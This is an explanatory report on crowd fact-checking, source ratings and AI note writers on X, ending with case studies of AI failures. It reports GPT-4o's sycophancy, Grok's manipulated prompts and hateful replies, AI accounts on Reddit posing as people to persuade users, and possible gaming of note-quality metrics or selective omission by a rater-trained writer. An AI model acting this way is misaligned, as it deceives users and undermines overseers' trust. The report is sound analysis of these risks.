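The researchers also used a GPT model to classify the posts as misleading or not. In the four days after a first note, the number of misleading posts rose by an estimated 3.8%, with an interval from a 0.7% fall to an 8.4% rise. The study therefore rules out a large short-term improvement, but not a small one.

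The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading may have become worse after their first note. They posted 10.2% more, and their number of misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, though the second increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The proportion of misleading posts hardly changed, so these accounts were posting more of everything. They may have been defying the note, but the study has no data on motives. It also leaves out accounts that disappeared before the researchers collected the data.

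In their review of research on the programme, Mohammadi and colleagues report earlier findings that people post less often after a note and write with more signs of careful thought. The newer study deserves more weight on posting frequency because of its size and matched comparison group. In that study, though, the author's later posts drew fewer reposts and replies per post in the first week after a note, which is its one hint of a penalty.

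### Followers mostly stay

People say in surveys that they would unfollow someone who spreads misinformation. In *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, Bobek and Pröllochs (2025) tested this by tracking the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts from March to August 2024. They compared accounts that had just received a public note with accounts that had not yet received one or never did.

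On average, a note changed daily follower growth by 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16. These accounts had been growing by about 0.27% a day before the note. The result rules out a mass departure, but a drop of 0.14 points would still cut growth by about half. Large accounts that received a note on the same day as the post grew more slowly, by 0.08 percentage points, but this result did not hold up when the researchers measured followers another way. The study also excluded accounts with more than ten notes and ended two weeks after each post, so it can't show whether a long record of corrections gradually shrinks an account's audience.

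A popular post brings in new followers whether or not it is true. Follower growth rose to 0.42% per day after a note appeared, but it also rose after posts that never had a public note. Comparing growth only before and after a note would therefore have suggested that notes attract followers. The popularity of the posts may also explain an earlier finding, which Mohammadi and colleagues cite, that small accounts often gain followers after a note.

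The same problem affects a study of likes. In *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that tweet authors' likes per tweet rose by about 42% in the first month after they received a note, then ran between 16% and 34% below the expected level for the next four months. This could reflect a burst of curiosity followed by a loss of trust, but the sample, from 2022 and early 2023, included authors whose notes the public never saw. Some of the pattern could instead come from authors who drew volunteers' attention during an unusually popular month and then returned to normal. The statistical method is meant to allow for such changes, but comparing public notes with hidden ones would be more convincing.

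Followers may stay because they followed the author for shared politics or enjoyment, not accuracy. The repost study fits this explanation, since notes cut reposts by 68% among people who had never interacted with the author, compared with 59% among people who had. Many followers may also never see the note, because it usually appears late.

### Penalties that platforms add

A platform can penalize sources for being wrong even if readers don't, but X does very little of this. Its recommendation algorithm doesn't reduce the reach of posts with notes, according to Chuai and colleagues, who also found no jump in account suspensions at the threshold for publishing a note. Elon Musk, who owns X, announced in October 2023 that posts with a published note would earn no share of advertising revenue. That affects only the corrected post, so the author's next one can still earn money.

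Facebook went further in the years when it relied on professional fact-checkers everywhere. In *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021), it announced that it would reduce the reach of all posts by anyone who repeatedly shared content that its fact-checking partners had debunked. Pages, groups and websites already faced such penalties. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) studied websites with at least two articles that fact-checkers had flagged as false within 90 days. Engagement per article fell by a median of 41% to 47%, depending on the set of fact-checks used. For Facebook groups in the same position, engagement per post fell by 31%.

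Despite these heavy penalties, the sources' total daily engagement did not fall in the long run. A site that loses 45% of its engagement on each article can make up the loss by publishing about 1.8 times as many articles. Meta also failed to keep repeat offenders out of its programmes for paying creators, according to What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), which examined 290 Facebook pages that had each been corrected by fact-checkers at least ten times between 2020 and 2025.

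Even so, Facebook users seem to have changed their behaviour more than X users did. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checks by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) from December 2021 to June 2023. They compared stories that AFP checked with similar stories that its journalists had proposed at daily editorial meetings but did not check. Publishing a fact-check more than doubled the deletion of posts about the story, and people who had posted about it became less likely to share misinformation later.

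Facebook's penalties may explain the difference, since a "false" verdict could reduce a user's reach and a note on X does not, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Facebook users were mostly sharing stories, whereas the X study counted original posts. The news site Indicator reported that AFP had dropped some of the comparison stories for lack of definitive evidence, so those stories may also have been less clearly false.

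The deletion study compared public notes with hidden ones on a platform where neither led to much punishment. In INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, Rui says the results show that "transparency matters more than punishment," but the study did not compare the two.

Bobek and Pröllochs suggest that platforms could reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly receive notes, or display an account's history of corrections. Either would turn notes into something like eBay's running total of ratings. It would also give groups more reason to attack the ratings, since forcing through a few bad notes could damage everything their target posted afterwards. The heaviest penalties might also fall on the most closely watched accounts rather than the least reliable ones. Chuai and colleagues advise pairing any special treatment of frequently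 corrected accounts with an appeals process and safeguards against coordinated notes.

### Crowds can rate outlets, but do readers use the ratings?

A crowd can also rate sources directly instead of judging individual claims. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked 1,010 Americans in one experiment and 970 in another how much they trusted each of 60 news sources. These included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites, and sites that published fabrications. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other sites. With the two parties weighted equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

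That is much closer than the agreement between crowds and professionals on single articles, which was about 0.66 in the best-known study. An outlet's reputation reflects hundreds of stories, so one confusing story makes little difference. The task was also easier, because a list that ranges from national newspapers to fabricated news will produce a high correlation even if raters can't tell a careful newspaper from a slightly careless one.

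The ratings also depended heavily on familiarity. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who had never heard of a source, the crowd became much worse at separating good sources from bad. People distrusted names they didn't recognise, which worked because most of the bad sites were obscure. The same habit would hurt an excellent new source and favour an unreliable but well-known chatbot.

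An accurate rating is useful only if it influences people. NewsGuard employs journalists to grade news sites, and its browser extension shows the grades beside links. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that put these labels in people's social media feeds and search results. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites. The labels also did not make people noticeably better at recognising popular falsehoods about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

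One likely reason is that most people seldom visit such sites, so a label can do little to improve what they read. The study did find suggestive evidence that the heaviest readers of misinformation moved to better sources. If real, that shift matters more than the average effect, but the evidence comes from a small part of the sample.

Professionals assign NewsGuard's grades, and grades from a crowd might have even less effect. In an experiment by Dennis et al. (2023), which Zhou and colleagues cite, experts' ratings of news sources reduced belief in misinformation more than a crowd's ratings did. Labels may therefore work better as an input to a platform's ranking, which is how Pennycook and Rand intended them to be used. Readers would then see less of a poorly rated source without having to notice its grade or act on it.

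### The price of admitting a mistake

Experiments suggest that a source can lose trust by correcting itself. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues found that when a news outlet corrected its own story, people's beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell.

The water example shows why sensible readers might react this way. Suppose the site calls the water safe and then discovers that it isn't. If it keeps quiet, its standing stays at 62% until someone else finds out. If it publishes a correction, readers learn for certain that it made a mistake. Real readers know that good outlets also make mistakes, so they would not lower its standing to zero, but the correction still tells them about an error they might never have heard of otherwise.

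An outlet that corrects itself may therefore lose trust to a competitor that makes the same mistakes and says nothing. Outside checking would reduce this disadvantage. If the competitor's errors were likely to come out anyway, admitting them early would do little further harm to its reputation, and readers could learn to distrust silence more than corrections. A reputation system could also record who found each error and give sources some credit for correcting errors before anyone else complained.

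### Wikipedia's list

Wikipedia's volunteer editors penalize unreliable sources. They keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, with ratings from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", which means that editors should normally not cite the source. In 2017, after a long public discussion, editors deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper. The software now warns anyone who tries to add a link to a deprecated source, and other editors can remove the citation by pointing to the earlier decision.

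Wikipedia editors write these ratings and also have to follow them. A reader who sees a NewsGuard label can ignore it, but an editor who ignores Wikipedia's list will probably have to defend the citation to other editors. A rating also applies to the source's future articles, so nobody has to refute each one separately. A newspaper with a poor rating loses citations and some prestige, but the harm is probably modest because few of its readers come to it through Wikipedia's footnotes.

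Editors settle these ratings by judging which side had the better arguments under Wikipedia's policies, not by counting votes, and the judge is usually an editor who took no part in the discussion. This makes it harder to win with fake accounts, but it gives experienced editors a lot of influence, and conservative critics complain that the list is harsher on right-wing outlets. Discussions can take weeks, and editors mostly hold them about sources that keep coming up, so a new site can do a lot of damage before it has a rating.

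The ratings can vary by subject and by date. Wikipedia's editors, for example, still treat the technology site CNET's older work as reliable, but they downgraded its later articles after it published error-filled stories written with AI. Their guideline on sources makes no such distinction between AI models. It treats machine-generated text as generally unreliable, whichever model produced it, so a developer can't earn a better rating on Wikipedia by making a more accurate model.

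## Do human raters keep AI note writers reliable?

X treats AI writers almost the opposite way from Wikipedia. Each AI note writer on X has its own record, and those with the best records are allowed to write the most notes. AI notes go through the same rating and scoring as notes written by people. The scheme began on 2 September 2025 and is probably the closest thing yet to a live test of whether a crowd can police AI sources.

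### How an AI account earns its quota

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, set out the rules. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), so this is X's account of its own system. A developer registers an account with a verified email address and phone number, then submits 50 test notes. Software checks them in three ways:

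1. At least 95% must have links that load.
2. At least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse.
3. A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether people would find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

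None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A politely worded note with a working link could pass all three even if it misstates what the linked page says, so raters have to catch the error.

Once an account passes, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / all rated notes

An account's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful notes, divided by its total. Helpful notes are those that were published, and unhelpful notes are those that raters rejected. The total also includes unresolved notes with at least ten ratings. An account with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%, so it may submit 50 notes a day. With a hit rate of 20%, it could submit 500.

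| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An AI account's limit drops to two notes a day if raters reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict. The formula also sets a higher standard than most volunteers meet. Human writers average 10.4% helpful notes and 9.0% unhelpful ones. The difference, a hit rate of 1.4%, would normally earn an AI account the minimum of five notes a day.

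A good record also gives an account more posts to choose from. Newcomers see a list of about 430 posts a day on which several users have requested a note. Accounts whose published notes outnumber their rejected ones by at least 100 over 90 days can use a list of about 24,000 posts a day. Posts can make this longer list with much weaker signs of doubt from users.

Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to submit notes to raters, and 19 of those remain active. Of the 33 that never submitted notes to raters, only five failed on quality, while 13 didn't finish their 50 test notes and 15 passed but went no further. Miller and colleagues don't explain why 13 of the accounts that did submit notes later stopped, so their departure can't be attributed to the raters.

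### What raters think of AI notes

The R Street Institute, a think tank, studied 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. X published 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. When raters reached a verdict, they approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human ones. R Street uses these results to argue against European-style content rules and state AI laws, but the results come from public data that others can check.

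The comparison favors the AI accounts. They can submit only notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of the human notes called a post not misleading and could not be published. Excluding those notes raises the human publication rate from 8.9% to about 10.8% (8.9 / 0.824). AI accounts also choose from posts that users have already questioned, whereas volunteers can write about any post.

Two AI accounts did much worse than the average volunteer. Raters approved only 31.6% and 46.2% of their notes that reached a verdict. But together those accounts wrote just 318 notes, about 1% of the AI total, while the seven busiest accounts all had approval rates above 86%. A quota tied to performance should produce this pattern, though good developers may also have put more work into their accounts.

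For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write the notes. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X labels AI notes, so raters' attitudes to AI may have affected the results.

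Yet X published only 13.1% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings. So Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 to 0.18.

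The most common complaint about AI notes in R Street's data was that the post didn't need a note. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of the "Not Helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Li and Bakker's AI note writer had the same weakness, even though it skipped about 29% of posts because it classified them as unlikely to be seen as misleading.

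Developers can learn from such complaints. Nathan Young, who launched an early AI note writer and described it in *World's First AI Community Note*, found that its first version produced too many poor notes. According to R Street, he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions, and the results improved.

X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, now produces far more notes than any other AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues see this as evidence that it uses volunteers' time well. It saves ratings partly by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

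### Do AI notes arrive sooner?

The three studies seem to disagree about speed. R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict and human notes took 6.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Li and Bakker's writer and a volunteer both wrote notes on a post, 66% of the human notes came first. But Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, not counting notes it later deleted.

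These results are compatible because the studies measured different stages. R Street timed the raters, who spend about as long on either kind of note. The other two studies compared when the notes were written, which depends on how soon an AI account can see a post. Li and Bakker's writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. In June 2026, the median post was ten hours old when it reached the shortest list and three hours old when it reached the longest, and a tenth of posts reached the longest list within nine minutes. An AI account with a strong record can therefore often write first, but a newcomer usually can't.

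None of the three studies compares how long AI and human notes take to appear publicly after the original post, the delay that matters most to readers. The Community Writer wrote 52% of published notes, and these received 55% of the views, or about 13% more views per note than everyone else's. Miller and colleagues attribute this to its speed, but it may also have picked more popular posts.

### What raters catch and what they may miss

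Raters have stopped some serious mistakes. In October 2025, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note never won approval. Raters also blocked a note that described Donald Trump, then president, as a "private citizen". But rating can't stop people from sharing a draft. A screenshot of the Boston note spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on it.

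It is harder to know how many mistakes raters miss. R Street, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all judged AI notes by how raters scored them, and none had independent experts check whether the notes were true. The reviewers who found 97.5% of vaccine notes entirely accurate examined notes written before X admitted AI writers.

This gap in the evidence matters because X trained its writer to win raters' approval. One of the two models that draft notes for the Community Writer is a version of Grok trained on what people had found helpful. Another version of Grok predicts whether raters will like each draft, and the system discards those that seem likely to fail. Most of the time this should favour accurate notes. But raters can quickly see whether a note is clear, calm and full of links, while discovering that a linked study doesn't support the note takes much longer, so the process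 could also favour notes that only look well supported. Chatbots can become sycophantic in a similar way when developers train them on users' approval.

The Community Writer has some protection against weak evidence. For posts with pictures or video, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says footage is old, the cited page must show exactly the same footage. This check should work well for the two-year-old bombing video, but it wouldn't reveal that a note had misread a drug trial.

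The quota also gives AI accounts a reason to avoid contentious posts. Suppose an account has had 20 of its 100 notes published and none rejected, which earns it the full limit of 500 notes a day. It then writes 100 accurate notes on disputed election claims, and raters approve five and leave the rest unresolved. Its hit rate falls from 20% to 12.5% (25 of 200), and its daily limit falls to 125.

The Community Writer already selects posts by how likely a note is to succeed. On the longest list, a model discards 83% of posts, including about a quarter of the list's posts where a human note succeeded. But AI accounts still write political notes. In R Street's data, X published 15.8% of AI accounts' political notes, compared with 5.7% of political notes by humans.

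An account can also raise its hit rate by deleting notes that are likely to be rated unhelpful. X still counts a deleted note in the total, but not as unhelpful. If the account with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes had deleted those five before the verdict, its hit rate would have been 15% instead of 10%, and its limit 200 notes a day instead of 50. Early deletion spares volunteers from rating a bad note, but it improves an account's record without improving its notes, so anyone comparing AI accounts should count deletions as failures. Miller and colleagues do this in their comparison of note quality.

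### When writers and raters rely on the same AI

A crowd is useful because its members make different mistakes. Suppose two raters each wrongly approve one bad note in ten. If their errors are independent, both will approve only one bad note in a hundred. If both ask the same chatbot and believe it, they will both be wrong whenever it is, perhaps on one bad note in ten. The bridging algorithm could not detect this, because a left-leaning and a right-leaning rater who had copied the same answer would look the same as two who had agreed independently.

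There are signs that this could happen. Grok helps write the Community Writer's notes, and it found the evidence for Li and Bakker's notes. Volunteers use it too, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to Grok. Nobody knows how many raters ask Grok about a note before voting on it.

Using several different models would help. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared Grok's verdicts with those of Perplexity, another AI system that answers questions on X. The two systems agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. One of them must have been wrong in many of those cases, but they were not both making the same mistake.

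### One company's model writes half the notes

AI accounts came to write more than half of the programme's visible notes within a year. Columbia Journalism Review found that eight of them were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day in the autumn of 2025. Indicator found that the AI share had reached about 18% by January 2026, and that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. The Community Writer alone exceeded that share in June.

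Human note-writing is also concentrated. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the top 7.5% of writers had written half of the published notes since January 2024. But about 40,000 people write notes each month, so even a small percentage of them is a large and varied group. Eight accounts are not such a group, and some may share an operator, since the Community Writer runs several.

Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows that people value them. Raters do approve these notes, but they can only judge notes that someone proposes. Suppose the Community Writer tended to overlook false claims that helped its owner's businesses. Each note it wrote could be accurate and deserve approval, and the bias would lie in the notes it didn't write. This bias would resemble that of the chatbot that favours its advertisers without saying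 anything false. Researchers could look for such a pattern in X's public data, but rating individual notes would not reveal it.

Volunteers can still cover some posts that AI writers miss. Among posts with a published note in June 2026, 30% had no AI note, proposed or published. Another 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw those AI notes and felt no need to write their own, but volunteers may never have noticed some of the posts.

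X has tried to treat its own AI note writer, the Community Writer, like any other. It gets its posts through the same public interface, has the same quota, and runs on code that anyone can copy. But its model is a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data, and other developers seem unable to build a rival because X bars them from using its content to train a "foundation or frontier model".

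### Are volunteers losing interest?

If AI note writers drive volunteers away, fewer people will be left to check that AI notes are reliable. The number of notes halved from 120,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 in May, according to an NBC News report cited by Gizmodo, but AI note writers can't have caused that fall because X had not yet admitted them.

Grok may have contributed to the fall in activity. X made Grok available in public threads in March 2025, and users could then ask it instead of waiting for a note. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project the programme's later activity. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. But the baseline is short and includes the busy January, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

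Bobek and colleagues reached a different conclusion, finding that questions to Grok about a post did not predict how much note-writing followed. They argue that Grok complements the volunteers. Both findings could be right. If some volunteers stopped writing notes altogether because of Grok, notes would become scarcer on every post, including those nobody had asked Grok about, and a comparison between posts would not show the decline.

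The evidence on whether AI note writers replace human ones is also mixed. R Street found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, and concluded that AI was adding to human work rather than replacing it. However, its data end in March 2026, before the largest increase. X reports that notes published per day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them, all other writers combined were publishing about 11% fewer notes than a year earlier (1.86 × 0.48 ≈ 0.89).

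New volunteers were leaving sooner even before AI writers became common. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in late 2024. Getting a first note published seemed to raise the chance of writing a second by about ten percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

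A shortage of raters would be more serious than a shortage of writers, because AI can write notes in place of people but X still relies on human raters to judge every note. In June 2026, 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings, and a note needs roughly ten at minimum to be published.

### Human feedback on AI drafts

In February 2026, X began testing collaborative notes, which Grok drafts after an experienced writer flags a post. Volunteers then rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts up to 5 May.

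The feedback improved the notes, with final versions scoring higher than first drafts. The gains were larger when Grok acted on a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. Grok was most likely to adopt criticism of its sources (37.7% of such suggestions) and almost never adopted statements of personal values. About one in twenty suggestions was an objection to using AI at all.

Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were published, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main obstacle was again a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

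The volunteers were also unusually active and politically polarised, and 83.3% had already earned the right to write notes. Still, about three quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so the experiment reached posts that other writers had missed. Those posts may have been harder to correct, which could partly explain the low publication rate.

### Grok's replies skip the raters

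When someone tags Grok in a thread, its answer appears immediately, without any volunteer's approval. X therefore publishes output from the same family of models both with and without volunteer review.

In the test by Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other (57.9% against 59.3%), but the test covered only 188 posts and three fact-checkers. An earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, found a wider gap (54.5% against 64.0%). The larger sample deserves more weight, though it is still too small to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

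These figures don't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time, because many posts mix true and false claims, and even the professionals often chose different labels. They also don't show whether Grok was more or less accurate than the AI notes that raters approve, because nobody has tested those notes the same way.

Grok's answers influence people. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People who asked Grok to check a post were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Grok has to satisfy only the person who asked, without the approval from raters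 in both camps that an AI note needs before the public sees it.

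## Have users noticed when AI systems misled them?

Unlike the volunteers who rate notes on X, people who ask a chatbot for advice mostly aren't looking for mistakes, and they may have no reason to suspect that it has misled them. Users have still caught some AI failures within hours. Others went on for weeks or months, and a few came to light only because somebody tested the system or admitted responsibility. The table compares six cases.

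| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed first | How long it took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattered users and encouraged rash decisions | A few testers had doubts before launch, and user feedback later helped to confirm them | 3 days to notice, 5 to undo | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| Grok, May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions | Users and a reporter | Hours | xAI restored Grok's old instructions |
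| Grok, July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies | xAI says it saw the public replies the next morning | 16 hours | xAI paused the replies and removed the instructions behind them |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Bugs made some answers worse | Users | About 3 weeks to an investigation, 6 to a full fix | Anthropic fixed three bugs |
| AI accounts on Reddit, 2024–2025 | Posed as people to change users' opinions | No user, according to the researchers, though Reddit hid many of the accounts | 4 months | The researchers told the moderators |
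| Voting information, October 2026 | Seven AI products gave some wrong or outdated answers | A nonprofit's testers | Unknown | Microsoft reported improvements to Copilot |

Users noticed failures most quickly when they were public, blatant and the same for everyone, and noticed slowly or not at all when they were private, subtle or tailored to one person. The six cases in the table are too few to prove a rule, and they probably make users look more alert than they are, because the table can't include failures that nobody has discovered.

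### Grok's public outbursts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it reads a user's question. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). People who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's statistics got passages about the killing of white farmers. When users told Grok it was off topic, it apologised and went straight back to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the pattern the same day.

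People could see that something was wrong without expert knowledge. The replies were public, so people could compare them and see that the same thing was happening to others. Screenshots preserved the evidence after X apparently deleted the replies.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the old prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update brought some discarded instructions back into use. One of them told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, is that the instructions made Grok match the tone of whatever thread it was in, including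 hateful ones. Staff saw the replies the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours in all.

Public exposure helped stop both outbursts within a day, but exposing the first did not prevent the second. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial in May.

A less noticeable change to Grok lasted longer. Early in 2025, Grok had been naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In February, xAI admitted that its prompts had temporarily shielded the two men from such answers, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and withdrew the change. Yet The Decoder reports that tests in April found Grok still giving softer answers, although xAI said the prompt had not changed again. Outsiders could not tell why the answers were different. xAI may have retrained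 the model, or the change may have been accidental. A user who read one of these cautious answers would have seen nothing odd about it.

### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

In April 2025, an update made the model GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their conversations were private, but the fault was conspicuous and they all had the same model.

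According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a model update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had convinced staff that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

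OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval had probably helped cause the problem too. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

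So users rewarded the fault when they rated answers, then helped expose it within days. One likely reason is that a single answer just seems friendly, but after a weekend of such answers, or a look at other people's, users can easily see that the chatbot praises everything. Users may deserve only part of the credit, because OpenAI does not separate their complaints from what its own monitoring found.

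Users would also have struggled to work out what had changed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. It did not draw attention to this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes left out too much.

### Claude and the complaints that looked like noise

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. They were right, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints.

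The first of three separate bugs, on 5 August, sent some requests to servers meant for much longer documents. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. One could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, and the other could make the software miss the most probable next word. None of the bugs steered users towards an opinion, so this is a case of unreliability rather than manipulation.

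At first the fault affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

A hypothetical example shows why the early complaints did not stand out. Suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and about 10% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.06%, too small a change to notice. If 16% are degraded, it rises to about 3.3%.

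The complaints also contradicted each other. Once the system sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up messages there too, so one person could have a terrible session while another saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The third bug was intermittent, so it could affect the answer to a question on one attempt but not on the next. Someone who complained in public might therefore have heard from other users that Claude was working fine.

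Anthropic could not easily see the pattern either. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. They fixed the bugs during September, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

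User reports did eventually help Anthropic, which could match them to particular bugs when people described a specific change or gave an example of strange behaviour. A few people who could say what Claude did, with which model and on what day, would have been more useful than a hundred who said it seemed worse lately.

### Four months on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. Reddit also gives accounts a reputation score called karma.

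Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling its members or moderators. According to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models drafted 16 replies to each post selected for an answer, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winning reply was not harmful, and it was usually posted after a delay of at least 10 minutes so that its speed would not raise suspicion. For some posts, a model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the reply was tailored to those guesses.

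The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies written without personal details, 9% for replies from a model trained on the forum's past winners, and 3% for human commenters. This comparison favours the AI accounts because each of their comments was selected over 15 other drafts, while the human figure covers ordinary direct replies, including hasty ones. The researchers also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts, which had since disappeared. But the personalised replies still ranked in the top 2% when compared with individual members who had earned many deltas.

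The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They also collected more than 10,000 karma. The forum's moderators found that some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

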